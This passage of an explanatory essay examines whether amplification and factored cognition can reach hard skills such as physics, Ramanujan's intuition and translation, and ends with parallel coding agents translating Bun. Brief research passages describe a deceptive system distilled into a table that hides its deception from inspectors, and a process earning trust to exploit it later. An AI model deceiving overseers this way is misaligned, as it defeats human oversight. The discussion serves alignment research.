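Christiano tests the idea of amplification on a subject that takes years to learn. Suppose a group has to write a very good textbook on general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time. The group can be any size, but every member is a copy of H, a person who has never encountered calculus and works for only one day. H may be unable to understand the theory in a day, whatever H reads or hears. If so, nobody in the group will ever understand it, yet they have to write correct sentences that teach it to a reader.

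Christiano offered the task of writing this textbook as a hard problem for his own proposal, since iterated amplification can't reach a skill that the ideal tree lacks. He thought the most interesting obstacle was a concept slightly too complicated for any single copy to understand, and that the usual ways of organising people mostly fail to deal with it.

### Why more people don't supply a physicist

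Suppose the shortest possible course from school algebra to general relativity takes 1,000 days of study. One plan is to appoint a chief author and have everyone else gather material, draw diagrams, and check calculations for her. But she decides what the book says, so she still needs the 1,000 days.

Another plan is to give each person a chapter. Whoever writes the chapter on black holes can ignore the chapter on gravitational waves, but still has to learn calculus, the geometry of curved spaces and Einstein's equation. Nearly every chapter needs this kind of groundwork, which takes up most of the 1,000 days, so splitting the book into 30 chapters doesn't reduce each person's study to a thirtieth.

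The group could also work as a relay, with each person learning a little and leaving notes for the next. Good notes would make the physics quicker to learn, because people would find better explanations. But the 500th person would start the day knowing no more than the first did, and would have to use the notes to learn whatever the others had learned. Ought's programmers sometimes spent a whole ten-minute turn catching up, and catching up on the physics could take hundreds of turns.

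Adding more people doesn't improve any of these plans. Although a million copies of H together work as many days as it takes to educate 1,000 physicists, none of them becomes a physicist.

### Working with things nobody has read

Christiano and Ought proposed several workarounds for this, which let people handle material they haven't read but don't make them learn faster.

The basic device in Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* is the pointer. A unit can write "What is [300] × [5019]?", where the brackets hide each number behind a label. The next unit sees only "What is #1 × #2?" and can open the labels or pass them on unopened.

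Pointers let units find the length of a list too long for anyone to read. A unit receives the question "What is the length of list #1?" It asks whether #1 is empty and learns that it isn't. It asks for the list without its first entry and receives a pointer, #2. It then asks for the length of #2, receives the answer as #3, asks for 1 + #3, and returns the result, #4, without seeing the number. The unit that receives the question about #2 does the same with a list one entry shorter, and the last unit finds its list empty and answers 0. A list of a million entries takes more than a million units, but none of them has to read an entry. Since every unit with a non-empty list takes the same steps, a system could store those steps once and reuse them for any list.

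Pointers can also refer to other agents. An agent might receive the message "Let @2 and @3 debate question #1" and have two earlier helpers debate, each with the memory of its own session. In Christiano's scheme, asking an agent a question creates a new version that remembers the exchange, while the old version stays unchanged and available. Nobody can restore a human participant to an earlier state of mind, so Ought suggested giving the notes from that point to a different person and accepting that some of what the first person had in mind would be lost.

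In the most general version of the scheme, the agents share a large memory. Any agent can run a program on that memory and see only the result, or tell the system to output whatever a program returns.

The system can compute anything a computer can, because each unit could carry out one step of a universal Turing machine and would need to see only the current position on the tape to do so. Like the theorem on recursive decomposition, this argument leaves open where the program comes from.

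### Splitting up the decision about what to do next

Even with pointers, a unit has to read its own question and choose the next step. Christiano's meta-execution divides that work too. Whenever a unit would have to choose a step, the system instead asks another group of units, "What action should we take in context #1?" Here #1 is a pointer to the context, which units can open one layer at a time. Opening #1 might show a question that begins with the word #2 and continues with the words #3, and opening #2 might show a word that begins with the letter #4.

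The question of whether salt or sugar is more soluble might go like this:

1. Unit 1 receives the question as #1, unopened, and asks what kind of question it is.
2. Unit 2 opens only the words "Which is more soluble" and reports that #1 compares #2 and #3 by the property #4.
3. Unit 1 asks how to measure #4. Unit 3 opens #4 and describes a method, the amount that dissolves in a litre of water, which reaches unit 1 as #5.
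4. Unit 1 asks for the result of applying #5 to #2 and to #3. Unit 4 finds 360 grams for salt and unit 5 finds 2 kilograms for sugar. Unit 1 receives these results as #6 and #7.
5. Unit 1 asks which result is larger. Unit 6 sees two weights and nothing else, and answers #7.
6. Unit 1 returns #3.

No unit has read the whole question. Unit 6 doesn't know that the weights have anything to do with dissolving, and unit 1 never learns which substances it compared. But unit 1 understands why its plan works, because measuring two things and comparing the results is a sensible way to find out which has more of a property.

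Christiano allows the division to go on until only yes-or-no questions are left, such as whether a number is zero. This can take a great many operations. If a task takes 20 steps and a group needs 1,000 operations to choose each step, the task takes 20,000 operations. Christiano therefore gives the first agent a budget of, say, a billion operations, and it passes on part of this budget with every question. An agent that runs out has to reply at once, though it may reply that it needs more.

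Meta-execution was meant to improve security as well as ability, since a person who opens a harmful message piece by piece may not be affected by it. It seems to have attracted little further work. When Liam Donovan asked how to learn more about it (*All of Liam Donovan's Comments + Replies*), the alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied that he wasn't sure it was still relevant and hadn't seen it discussed much recently.

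The same method could check a sentence in the textbook, such as the claim that a freely falling object follows the straightest path through curved space and time. One unit would look up the definition of a straightest path, and others would substitute it into the equations and do the algebra line by line. H can do each step. So if the memory already holds the theory in formal terms, units could plausibly confirm that a sentence follows from it.

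Deciding which sentence to write is harder. A good author knows what will confuse a reader who has just learned about curvature, and no copy of H learns enough physics to be confused in that way. The group could build an imaginary student out of many units and ask it questions, but the student's understanding would also have to be spread across people who don't individually understand the physics.

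### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out his doubts about the proposal in 2018, and the institute published them with Christiano's replies. He had asked Christiano what the system would look like before training compressed it into a single model. Christiano described people who live for one day and pass around the phone numbers of other agents without knowing the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

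The name comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules so well that the room can hold a conversation in Chinese. Searle used the example to argue that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese, but that the man can't use it to order the food he likes, because he doesn't know what he is writing.

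By the same reasoning, if a million people who know only algebra run a program that understands physics, the understanding belongs to the program. The people's good sense and good intentions don't influence the program, because they can't tell what it is doing. Yudkowsky didn't see how a great many small, not very bright agents could produce a large understanding unless they were running code they didn't understand, the code of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the breadth of human ability. But then somebody would have to supply that code, and amplification was supposed to be a safe way to get such a machine.

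Christiano had challenged Yudkowsky to name a bottleneck that the system couldn't pass, and Yudkowsky chose the invention of Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks. Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors. The Hessian is a table of second derivatives that describes how the slope of the error changes as the parameters change. For a network with a million parameters, it has a trillion entries, far too many to work with. Hessian-free optimisation avoids writing out the table by calculating how the slope changes in one direction at a time.

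Yudkowsky's agents run for at most one day in total. They start with arithmetic and can understand algebra by the end of the day. He asked how a system of such agents could invent Hessian-free optimisation without simply running an AGI. He chose this method because he knew of no everyday comparison for it. Acceleration gives people some idea of a second derivative, but he doubted that any metaphor could explain Hessian-free optimisation well enough for someone to use it in an engineering design. Even if such a metaphor existed, a person who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to think of it. Without one, the agents would be in the position of "an immortal dog that's been trained to operate a Turing machine".

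The textbook example is well chosen because it rules out the usual way of conveying a technical idea to people without the background, which is to give them a rough picture. But it is a challenge to explain how the system would work, and doesn't prove that it can't. Yudkowsky said he wasn't sure he understood Christiano's system.

### Christiano's replies

Christiano answered that the obvious way to settle the matter was to run the experiment. He didn't propose starting with Hessian-free optimisation, because developing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time, though he thought such systems could do things that seemed to him even harder. He first wanted to know more precisely what Yudkowsky expected to fail. He thought they disagreed about how far thinking can be decomposed, and hoped to find simple tasks on which their intuitions differed.

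He agreed with part of the objection. Well-meaning agents can together search for something harmful, so amplification is useful only if it increases ability without this happening. He also agreed that amplification can't do better than letting the person think for as long as they like, but he didn't consider that a serious limit because he expected even people with only a short time each to eventually reach good enough answers.

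Yudkowsky thought a civilisation of long-lived copies of Paul Christiano could do well. But the training scheme gave each person only a day, because nobody could collect enough examples if each took a month. He wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel.

How long each person works may matter more than how many people there are. In the discussion that followed *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, one participant thought that large teams of scientists with a week each could plausibly match any human intellectual progress. After a day or two of catching up, each scientist would still have several days for new work. The same participant thought that ten million scientists with ten minutes each couldn't replace even one with a week, despite having nearly 10,000 times as many minutes in total, unless they acted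 as "human transistors". Another feared that even a week might be too short, since a scientist could spend all of it reading what had happened so far.

Christiano replied that knowledge can be divided as well as work. A theory might be that reality is the only thing that satisfies both A and B, with one person responsible for A and another for B. Yudkowsky had once used calculus as an example of knowledge that couldn't be divided like this. Christiano claimed that people can distribute anything they can formalise, because a formal statement breaks easily into parts. In his view, intuition helps people reach quickly what they would reach slowly by formal methods, and amplification allows plenty of time.

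This answer works well for the textbook's derivations but less well for discovering the theory, since nobody can distribute a formal statement before somebody has found it. For sudden insights, Christiano suggested a large search in which some units propose ideas and others evaluate them. But a powerful search may find an idea that fools the evaluators. It may also find a program that predicts observations very well but that nobody can analyze, which again raises Yudkowsky's worry about code that nobody understands. Christiano thought units could guard against this as long as they could divide the work of inspecting such a program.

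Ought was less confident about inspection. Its taxonomy includes a command that turns the whole tree of questions into data, so that other units can look for mistakes no individual could see. Ought warned that reasoning about a large computation in small pieces would probably be hard for the same reasons as solving any complex problem that way. A system that could inspect its own work like this could also improve its decompositions, but it might need good decompositions to do the inspection.

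### What each side would have to show

To defend his position, Yudkowsky would have to show that, for every arrangement of people, whenever the system succeeds, the people in it are running something they can't follow. Being unable to picture a good arrangement isn't enough, because a system that can run any program can certainly produce the text of a textbook. He would also need some way of telling when people can follow what they're running. In the salt-and-sugar example, nobody sees the whole question, but unit 1's plan still makes sense to unit 1. One participant in the discussion pointed out that company executives similarly know little of the detail but have a fair idea of the whole. For the textbook, the question is whether someone with one day and no calculus could have a fair idea of general relativity.

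Christiano's side would have to decompose a subject that nobody could learn in one session into questions that each make sense to the person who receives them. The participants would also have to find the decomposition themselves. If a physicist designed it, the experiment would test only whether people can follow instructions, much as the Towers of Hanoi experiment did with a language model.

One participant working on this approach expected that within one or two years there would be good demonstrations of people breaking such tasks into tiny pieces after moderate training, without just acting as human transistors. Two years later, another participant asked whether these demonstrations had appeared and thought they hadn't. The first replied that work on easier questions, including some physics problems, was making reasonable progress but much more slowly than hoped. This counts somewhat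 against the approach, but two years of work by a few people is only weak evidence about what is possible in principle.

Today's language models have already read about calculus and general relativity, so a comparable test for them would need a theory that isn't in their training data and is too long to learn within one context window.

### An obstruction with a proof

Only one obstruction in this debate has a proof. It concerns f, the random yes-or-no function from the first section. One person evaluates f by hearing a whole string at one bit per second, and each copy of that person can listen for at most N seconds in total.

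We claim that no model trained by iterated amplification, starting from the empty policy ∅, can do better than guess the value of f for strings of N + 1 bits. To prove this, let T be the table of f for all strings of up to N bits.

- The empty policy can run without any values of f, so T is certainly enough for it.
- Suppose that T is enough to run some model A. The amplified system A⁺ consists of runs of A, ordinary computation and sessions with the person. In a session the person hears at most N bits, and so can only give values that are in T. Therefore T is enough to run A⁺ as well.
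- The next model learns only from A⁺'s answers, which contain nothing about f beyond T. Therefore T is also enough to run that model, and by induction every later one.
- Since f is random, T gives no information about its value for any string of N + 1 bits. Every model in the chain has a one in two chance of being right about each such string.

If each character of text takes eight bits, ten minutes of listening is enough for 75 characters, or about one line. A day is enough for 10,800 characters, or around 1,800 words.

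Pointers don't help, because the person has to hear the string itself. Extra copies of the person don't help either. If one copy hears the first half of a string and another hears the second, they can find the value of f for each half, but these values are unrelated to the value for the whole. If f had some structure, the values for the halves might be enough. For example, if f recorded whether the number of 1s in a string was odd or even, two copies could each take half the string and easily combine their answers. The limit would also disappear if the system could save the person's state of mind after N seconds and continue from it in a new session.

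### Knowledge that the world can supply again

Unlike a random function, general relativity has a short set of principles and equations that connect its results, so people can derive one result from others. The proof therefore doesn't show that the textbook is out of reach.

The impossibility argument applies more closely to abilities that people have learned and can use only with everything in mind at once. A scientist may be good at judging a hypothesis only while holding all of it in her head, so short sessions with her would never bring out that skill. Christiano discussed this case and credited Wei Dai, another participant in these debates, with pointing out the argument. He accepted that amplification couldn't extract the ability from her brain. The system would have to learn it again from scratch and, if the ability depended on facts about the world, collect those facts again.

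Christiano doesn't consider this a failure, because he never expected amplification to discover facts about the world without observing it. He wants a policy that responds well to whatever data it receives. The important question is whether people who had never learned a skill could acquire it together when given the right data. The textbook's contributors could, for instance, measure the orbit of Mercury and the bending of starlight near the sun, which both support Einstein's theory. They wouldn't need access to Einstein's memory, but they would still have to find the theory that explains the measurements.

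The same reasoning applies to anything that helps to predict the world. If f gave tomorrow's weather, people could learn its values by waiting a day, even if the only forecaster who knew f didn't have time to hear the question. But some evidence takes decades to collect, and a rival that already had the knowledge would be ahead in the meantime.

Knowledge of a particular person is more like the random function, because much of it can be learned only from that person. Christiano accepts that one day may be too short to learn what someone values, however clever the listener, and that this may be a real obstruction. He doesn't think it matters much, because a system with only a basic grasp of what people want could avoid doing anything terrible, leave them in control, and learn the rest from them over a longer period. Professional skill is different because others can learn it from the world,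 though usually only through years of practice.

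## Reproducing the intuition of a mathematician or a translator

Tacit knowledge is skill that people can use but can't state as steps. Capability amplification passes work between units as questions and answers, so skills that nobody can put into words are obvious candidates for what it can't reach. The best-known example in this debate is a story about Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician of the early twentieth century.

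Ramanujan's friend P. C. Mahalanobis read him a puzzle. The houses on a street are numbered from 1 to n, and the numbers to the left of house x have the same total as those to its right. The task is to find n and x, given that n is more than 50 and less than 500. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction that solved the puzzle for streets of any length. Asked how he did it, he said it was clear to him at once that the answer was a continued fraction. He then asked himself which one, and it came to him.

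*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* uses this story as an objection to Christiano's scheme. Mathematicians have proved nearly all of Ramanujan's roughly 3,900 results, which shows that explicit reasoning can check them, but not that it could have found them.

### What Ramanujan saw

The numbers to the left of house x add up to x(x − 1)/2, and those to the right add up to n(n + 1)/2 − x(x + 1)/2. These are equal when x² = n(n + 1)/2. Multiplying by 8 and adding 1 gives 8x² + 1 = (2n + 1)². With p = 2n + 1 and q = 2x, this becomes

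p² − 2q² = 1.

Mathematicians call this a Pell equation. Dividing it by q² gives (p/q)² = 2 + 1/q², so p/q must be a fraction very slightly larger than √2. The standard way to find such fractions is to cut off the continued fraction

√2 = 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)))

at successive points, which gives 1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408 and so on. Every second fraction, starting with 3/2, solves the equation.

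| p/q | Houses on the street (n) | House (x) |
|---|---|---|
| 3/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 17/12 | 8 | 6 |
| 99/70 | 49 | 35 |
| 577/408 | 288 | 204 |
| 3363/2378 | 1,681 | 1,189 |

The answer to the puzzle is therefore house 204 on a street of 288.

Units with ten minutes each could check every line of this. The hard part is knowing to multiply by 8 and add 1, which makes sense only to someone who already suspects a Pell equation. One mathematically trained reader of the essay thought an experienced mathematician would see the connection within a minute, and Ramanujan, who worked on continued fractions for years, would have seen it immediately. Bruce Berndt, who has proved the 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, believes Ramanujan worked out every step of his results. Berndt says even the famous remark that 1729 is the smallest number that is a sum of two cubes in two ways wasn't spontaneous,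 because Ramanujan had written it down years earlier.

This makes the story less mysterious, but the difficulty for amplification remains. If the flash of insight depended on thousands of hours of practice, a unit with ten minutes doesn't have that practice and can't get it by asking a question.

### What a translator loses with half a sentence

In the French sentence *Il a posé un lapin à son avocat*, a unit that sees only *un lapin* will translate it as "a rabbit", and a unit that sees only *avocat* can't tell whether it means a lawyer or an avocado. The idiom *poser un lapin à quelqu'un* means to stand somebody up, so the man stood up his lawyer. A unit could find the idiom in a dictionary if it had a reason to look, but a dictionary is less help in deciding whether "stood up his lawyer" sounds right for the speaker. A good translator decides that from the whole passage, often without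 being able to give a rule.

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano credits the translation example to Wei Dai. A translator may need to see a whole sentence to use what she has learned, in which case copies of her who each see a few words can't use it. But the system could relearn French from the world, which it couldn't do with the values of a random function.

Christiano doesn't let one person read a whole sentence, even though it would easily fit into a ten-minute unit, for the sake of security, which was also a purpose of meta-execution. He hopes that very simple messages can't turn a person against the group. He estimates that ten people could invent about two million test messages a year. Because they would deliberately look for harmful messages, they could in effect test whether 100 million (10⁸) random messages contain one. He feels fairly safe relying on 10⁸ messages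 being harmless, but quite unsafe relying on 10³⁰. In the version of the scheme he describes, each person therefore handles only the billion or so most common queries.

A translator loses her skill here because of a safety rule, which a designer could relax. A novel's length alone can have the same effect, as it did in the book summaries.

### Losing a skill and learning it again

Christiano proposes to keep breaking tasks down anyway. Translation gets worse with each step of amplification, until the system may know no French and can only suggest looking in a dictionary. He accepts this as long as the system can relearn French from the information available to it, including the knowledge of human experts. The system would store what it learns, and Christiano argues that this store could hold as much as a model trained in some other way could learn.

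For translation, units might start by collecting books that exist in both languages. Some would propose rules, such as that *lapin* after *poser* doesn't mean an animal, and others would test each rule on sentences other than the ones that suggested it. The system would keep the rules that improved its translations. To match a skilled translator, it would need a huge number of small rules about tone and context, with weights for the many cases where they conflict. Units could follow the procedure for building this collection, but nobody could understand the whole collection.

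In a discussion of the proposal, Christiano said that a simple core of reasoning couldn't do such tasks after a few amplification steps, and would probably have to consult the world. Later steps differ from earlier ones only in having more computation and data. But each step uses the previous system a limited number of times. With ten calls per step, three steps allow 1,000 calls at the bottom of the tree. If each call reads one pair of sentences, the system needs six steps to read a million pairs once, before comparing any rules.

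The plan works only if people restricted to simple queries are still universal, meaning that enough of them together could become arbitrarily capable. Christiano imagines writing all their answers in a giant table. If the restricted people are universal, enough look-ups in that table alone would produce behaviour of any sophistication. He doesn't know whether such a small core exists. Assuming amplification works well, he gives even odds that it will rest on a core researchers understand explicitly rather than a messy one learned from people.

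Dai replies that understanding a request and splitting it sensibly, like translation, depend on knowledge that people can't state. If the system divides those tasks too, it may lose the ability to divide anything well. It would probably take requests too literally, because somebody with a shallow grasp of a language often doesn't notice that a sentence is ambiguous.

He also asked why anyone would use such units to relearn a language when machine learning can do it directly. Present-day language models support his point about capability, since they learned to translate from large amounts of text without anyone splitting the task. Christiano's answer is about safety. He argues that if people find and test the regularities, they understand why the resulting model is good, even if they don't understand every part of it. That is a reason to prefer the slower method if it works, but the argument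 doesn't show that the method works.

### Epistemic dominance and universality

Overseeing a system with mathematical intuition like Ramanujan's might not require reproducing his mind. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to define what it would mean for one system to know everything useful that another knows.

Let 𝔼 stand for an observer's expectations, and let 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² stand for those of two systems. From the observer's point of view, 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼² if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple property Φ of the two systems' beliefs,

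𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

In other words, whatever the observer learns about both sets of beliefs, her estimate of X is the one she expects 𝔼¹ to give. Let X be 1 if a conjecture is true and 0 if it is false. If 𝔼¹ gives the conjecture a 70% chance and 𝔼² gives it 95%, her estimate is 70%, because she thinks 𝔼¹ already reflects all the information in 𝔼². The definition doesn't require 𝔼¹ to be closer to the truth every time. No system could meet that standard, since even learning a true fact moves some estimates in the wrong direction.

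Most programs don't state beliefs, so an observer has to ascribe them. If a program outputs 1 for a number and would have output 0 if the number were composite, we can say it knows the number is prime. We might infer from a chess program's moves what it believes a pawn is worth. A question-answering system A *epistemically dominates* a computation C if A's answers dominate the beliefs that any reasonable method would ascribe to C.

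No fixed system can epistemically dominate every computation, so Christiano lets A grow with the computation C. He writes A[C] for the version of A with resources suited to C. The family is *ascription universal* if A[C] epistemically dominates C for every C. He calls the definition preliminary, mainly because it doesn't settle which methods of ascribing beliefs are reasonable.

For HCH, Christiano needs the claim that, for some constant k, HCH with budget kN epistemically dominates any computation that HCH could simulate with budget N. The budget limits how much work the tree may do. Simulating a theorem-prover gives the tree the prover's outputs, but dominating it also requires the tree to have any knowledge contained in the computation that produces them. Christiano has used the claim as an assumption and described similar statements as goals, but he hasn't proved it.

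The translator is a problem here too, because people who may read only short messages lose any knowledge they can use only on long ones. An observer who still has that knowledge won't regard the restricted system as dominant, even if it can otherwise learn anything. Christiano suggests judging the system from the viewpoint of someone who knows less, but then has to explain why that viewpoint is good enough. He compares this judgment to being told that you would expect an AI system to behave well if you didn't know much chemistry. He would find that reassuring, although the system might cause an accident that any chemist could have foreseen.

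### The price of understanding an intuition

One commenter on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* doubted that HCH would need only k times as many operations as a theorem-prover that reasons as Ramanujan did. To dominate the prover, HCH would probably have to work out how it operates and why its methods succeed, which might require a good theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. If the prover uses N = 1 million operations and k is 10, HCH would need ten million operations by the first estimate, but a trillion if understanding the prover takes N² operations. The commenter thought the number might grow faster than any power of N.

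Christiano replied that a universal reasoner may use an intuition simply because it works. Suppose a process P has produced a thousand mathematical statements, all of them true. HCH can check whether P has been reliable and, if so, trust its next statement without knowing how P found it. HCH has to understand more only when the intuition carries further information that P's track record can't confirm. For instance, an intuition that suggests a theorem might also suggest facts that nobody can test.

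Dai pointed out that a thousand successes can't show whether P always outputs true statements or does so only where somebody can check them. Both hypotheses predict the successes, so the odds between them don't change. If they started out equally likely, the second would still have a probability of almost 50%. Christiano saw no reason to start with equal odds, and argued that the second hypothesis leads to catastrophe only if P is pursuing its own aims and earning trust in order to exploit it. But then HCH does have to know about those aims, and it can't learn about them from a list of correct theorems.

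The commenter also objected that if overseers had to understand everything a model does, training it would amount to programming it by hand, inefficiently, through many small nudges. Christiano's counterexample is linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Fitting the line is far easier than guessing its slope, but the result probably contains no knowledge that the person who ran the regression lacks. Overseers need to know what a model has learned, which may take much less work than following everything it does.

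*Towards formalizing universality* gives some cases in order of difficulty. If a program makes predictions by applying axioms, HCH can test how well the axioms explain past data and then follow the same deductions. A program that simulates a room atom by atom is harder. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation may contain everything about them, but HCH has to work out which arrangements of atoms correspond to what they think and do.

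The hardest case resembles an unexplained intuition. To predict whether the stock market will rise, a program chooses a large table of numbers that satisfies many constraints and maximises a certain formula. One entry is the prediction. The others may describe real features of the economy, but nobody has labelled them. HCH would have to search for an interpretation under which the constraints fit known facts and the predictions are correct. Christiano hopes this search isn't much harder than finding the program was. He calls that hope speculative, and says he worries much more about opaque computations that "just work" than about agents that design other agents by explicit reasoning.

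A more cautious use of HCH would reject any computation it couldn't understand within the budget kN. That might be safe, but the system would lose the intuitions that take too much work to explain. Even the more permissive rule of trusting an intuition because it works assumes that the system already has one, while a scheme that starts from the empty policy has to produce its own.

### Where intuitions come from

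In *Intuition*, Rafael Harth argues that the word "intuition" only marks results we can't explain afterwards, not a separate way of thinking. People catch a ball without noticing any calculation, and they know that 8 × 5 is 40 without adding up eights, but they don't usually call either of these intuition. A mathematician who feels that a conjecture is true calls it intuition until she finds a proof, even though the proof doesn't change how she first reached the belief.

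On this view, all thinking consists of steps whose workings are hidden from the thinker. Harth calls these steps primitives. Most people have one for 8 × 5, chess players have primitives for judging how promising a position is, and Ramanujan had one that went straight from a puzzle to a continued fraction. Splitting a problem also uses primitives. When somebody works out 12 × 17 in her head, the idea of finding 10 × 17 first simply occurs to her.

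A scheme built on decomposition can't split a primitive, so it has to use the ones its people already have or help them form new ones, which can take thousands of hours of examples. Using experts as the units provides a good initial set, but Harth expects that the set can't grow much, because no unit works long enough. If H were Ramanujan, he could solve the street puzzle in an hour or even a minute, but the tree would still have difficulty with a problem that he could solve only after another ten years of practice.

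Harth also has a rough model of why long thinking is so powerful. Each answer a person gets improves the next question she asks. If every answer adds a fraction c to her progress, then after t questions her progress has grown by a factor of

(1 + c)ᵗ.

A unit that has time for 20 questions and gains 10% from each excellent answer multiplies its progress by about 6.7. A person who gains only 0.01% from each answer but asks 100,000 questions multiplies theirs by about 22,000. Harth admits that real progress is much less regular than this. He put the probability at 85% that Ought would fail to get people with 30 minutes each to solve the hardest exercise in an unfamiliar textbook.

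Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain works, doubts that reports can convey understanding. He pictures understanding as a very large number of small routines, each triggered by a cue. A programmer can rely on the rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac because a file path or a call to a system library triggers other routines that remind her of the exceptions. Byrnes compares this to a colleague who sits silently in a meeting until somebody proposes an idea he tried last week. In factored cognition, the colleague presents a report and leaves before the idea comes up, so he can't respond to it.

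Christiano's later designs partly address this, because a unit can keep pointers to earlier helpers and call them back. But somebody has to know when to call them, whereas Byrnes's colleague speaks up without being asked. A system could instead show every step of the work to every helper. With 1,000 helpers and 1,000 steps, that takes a million checks, which a computer can handle. Checking each step still wouldn't help if the cue is spread over many steps, as tone is spread over a chapter.

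### Practice that a model can store

Harth's argument applies to units that last only an hour. In iterated amplification, the trained model persists and can train on far more examples than any person could see. AlphaGo Zero is the clearest demonstration that distillation can build an intuition that no part of the system had at the start.

Its neural network began with random settings and no human games. For any position, the network gives a probability p(a) to every legal move a, and an estimate v of who will win. Suppose that it gives 60% to move A, 30% to B and 10% to C. The search then explores continuations 1,600 times, returning more often to moves that look promising. It discovers that A loses a group of stones eight moves later, and ends up having tried B 1,300 times, A 200 times and C 100 times. These counts give new probabilities, π, of about 81% for B, 13% for A and 6% for C. At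 the end of the game the result z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training changes the network so as to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

together with a small penalty on large parameters. The first term is small when the network predicts the winner correctly. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match those from the search.

The next time a similar position comes up, the network favours B immediately, and the search can spend its 1,600 attempts looking further ahead. The network learned from the searches made over about 29 million games. DeepMind rated the full program at 5,185 on the scale used for comparing Go players. Without search, the network scored 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the earlier AlphaGo version that used search to beat the European champion. So the network learned to pick strong moves without looking ahead, although much of the full program's strength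 still came from search.

An unlimited tree could play Go perfectly by examining every possible game, so AlphaGo Zero didn't exceed the limit of HCH. Distillation let a real computer do part of what such a tree could compute. Winning moves follow from the rules of Go, but the same method can't supply missing facts, such as what French speakers mean by *poser un lapin*.

Distillation can also make an intuition harder to oversee. In *Nuances with ascription universality*, Evan Hubinger imagines replacing a deceptive system with a table of everything it would have answered. The table does no reasoning, so an inspector who looks only inside it will find no deception, though its answers are just as harmful. A powerful amplified system could produce something like this when it trains its successor. Christiano replied that the table is easy to dominate, and that the overseer should aim to dominate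 the process that produced it. For AlphaGo Zero, that process includes millions of games.

### Which skills allow this kind of practice

Three features of Go made the training possible. The rules are exact, so the search can work out the consequences of any move. Every game ends with an undisputed result. A computer can easily play millions of games. An opponent isn't essential. Christiano notes that MuZero, a later DeepMind program, seems to use the same framework for single-player games. MuZero also learned its own model of each game instead of receiving the rules, but this took a great deal of play, which was again easy to generate.

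Much of mathematics has these features once somebody has chosen a statement to prove. Software can check every step of a formal proof without relying on anyone's taste, so a model can practise proving things and may well learn to recognise a Pell equation as quickly as Ramanujan did. Choosing which statements are worth proving is different, because the software accepts a correct proof of a dull identity just as it accepts one that opens a new field. Judging which research to pursue is even further from Go, because the research may take years to produce results.

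A model can learn translation without any search from the huge number of examples in existing books. To surpass them with AlphaGo Zero's method, it would need a way to score new translations. Two excellent versions of a poem may have hardly a word in common, and readers may disagree about which is better. Each judgement takes a reader minutes or hours, compared with a fraction of a second for a move in Go. A model that predicts readers' opinions would be fast enough to consult millions of times, but training against it that often may produce sentences that score well but sound wrong to a native speaker.

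## Large software projects by many coding agents

Software is a natural place to try dividing a very large project among language models, because a computer can run a program thousands of times a day and report what fails, whereas a translated text needs a reader to judge it. In May 2026, one engineer used up to 64 copies of a model at once to translate more than half a million lines of code in 11 days. The players in Ought's longest relay had spent nearly seven hours without fixing one faulty line. The copies benefited from much later technology, but they also started each task with far better material than the relay players had.

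### Translating Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers have to make sure every piece of memory is released exactly once. Mistakes in doing this kept causing crashes and leaks. Rust, another language, releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of the mistakes that Zig allows.

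*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to move Bun's 535,496 lines from Zig to Rust. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Anthropic made the model, owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he isn't a neutral source, but outsiders can check some of his account. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) searched his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found the names of 563 Rust source files from the new Bun.

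Sumner used about 50 workflows, which are loops that hand out pieces of work to copies of the model and collect the results. Before translation began, he spent about three hours discussing with the model how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and the model wrote the conclusions into a guide.

Managing memory was harder. A function in one file may pass a piece of memory to functions in several others, so a unit given only the first file can't determine when to release it. Sumner had a workflow trace the fields of every data structure through the program, propose how long each piece of memory had to last, and have two other copies try to find faults in the proposal. The workflow stored the results in a table that every later unit could consult.

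After a trial on three files, the system translated all 1,448, averaging about 370 lines each. One copy translated a file, two reviewed the result and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers worked in separate contexts, without the translator's reasoning, and had instructions to find reasons why the code wouldn't work. One of them caught code that set a library to close a connection later but freed the connection's memory immediately. The code compiled cleanly, but the library would have kept using the freed memory.

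None of the translated code worked yet. Once Sumner's workflows had split the program into about 100 packages, the compiler reported some 16,000 errors, or about 250 for each of the 64 copies. A workflow sorted these by package and file and handed them out to the copies. When the program compiled, the copies worked through failing tests instead. The number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and on 14 May the whole suite passed on all six types of machine. On Linux, the suite contained more than 60,000 tests and nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner says that nobody skipped or deleted a test.

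The compiler and the tests gave Bun's units a list of faults, each with a location and a message. This list was nearly as compact as the position of the disks in the Towers of Hanoi, and a unit could start on a fault without reading how the project had reached its current state.

### What the engineer decided and what went wrong

Sumner made two main decisions himself: to translate everything at once rather than gradually, and to keep the old program's structure, leaving more natural Rust for later. Keeping the structure made the work much easier to divide, because an agent that wasn't sure what a function should do could check the Zig version instead of deciding how Bun ought to work.

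For most of the 11 days, he also read the output and looked for recurring problems. When he found one, he changed the workflow's instructions rather than correcting the code by hand.

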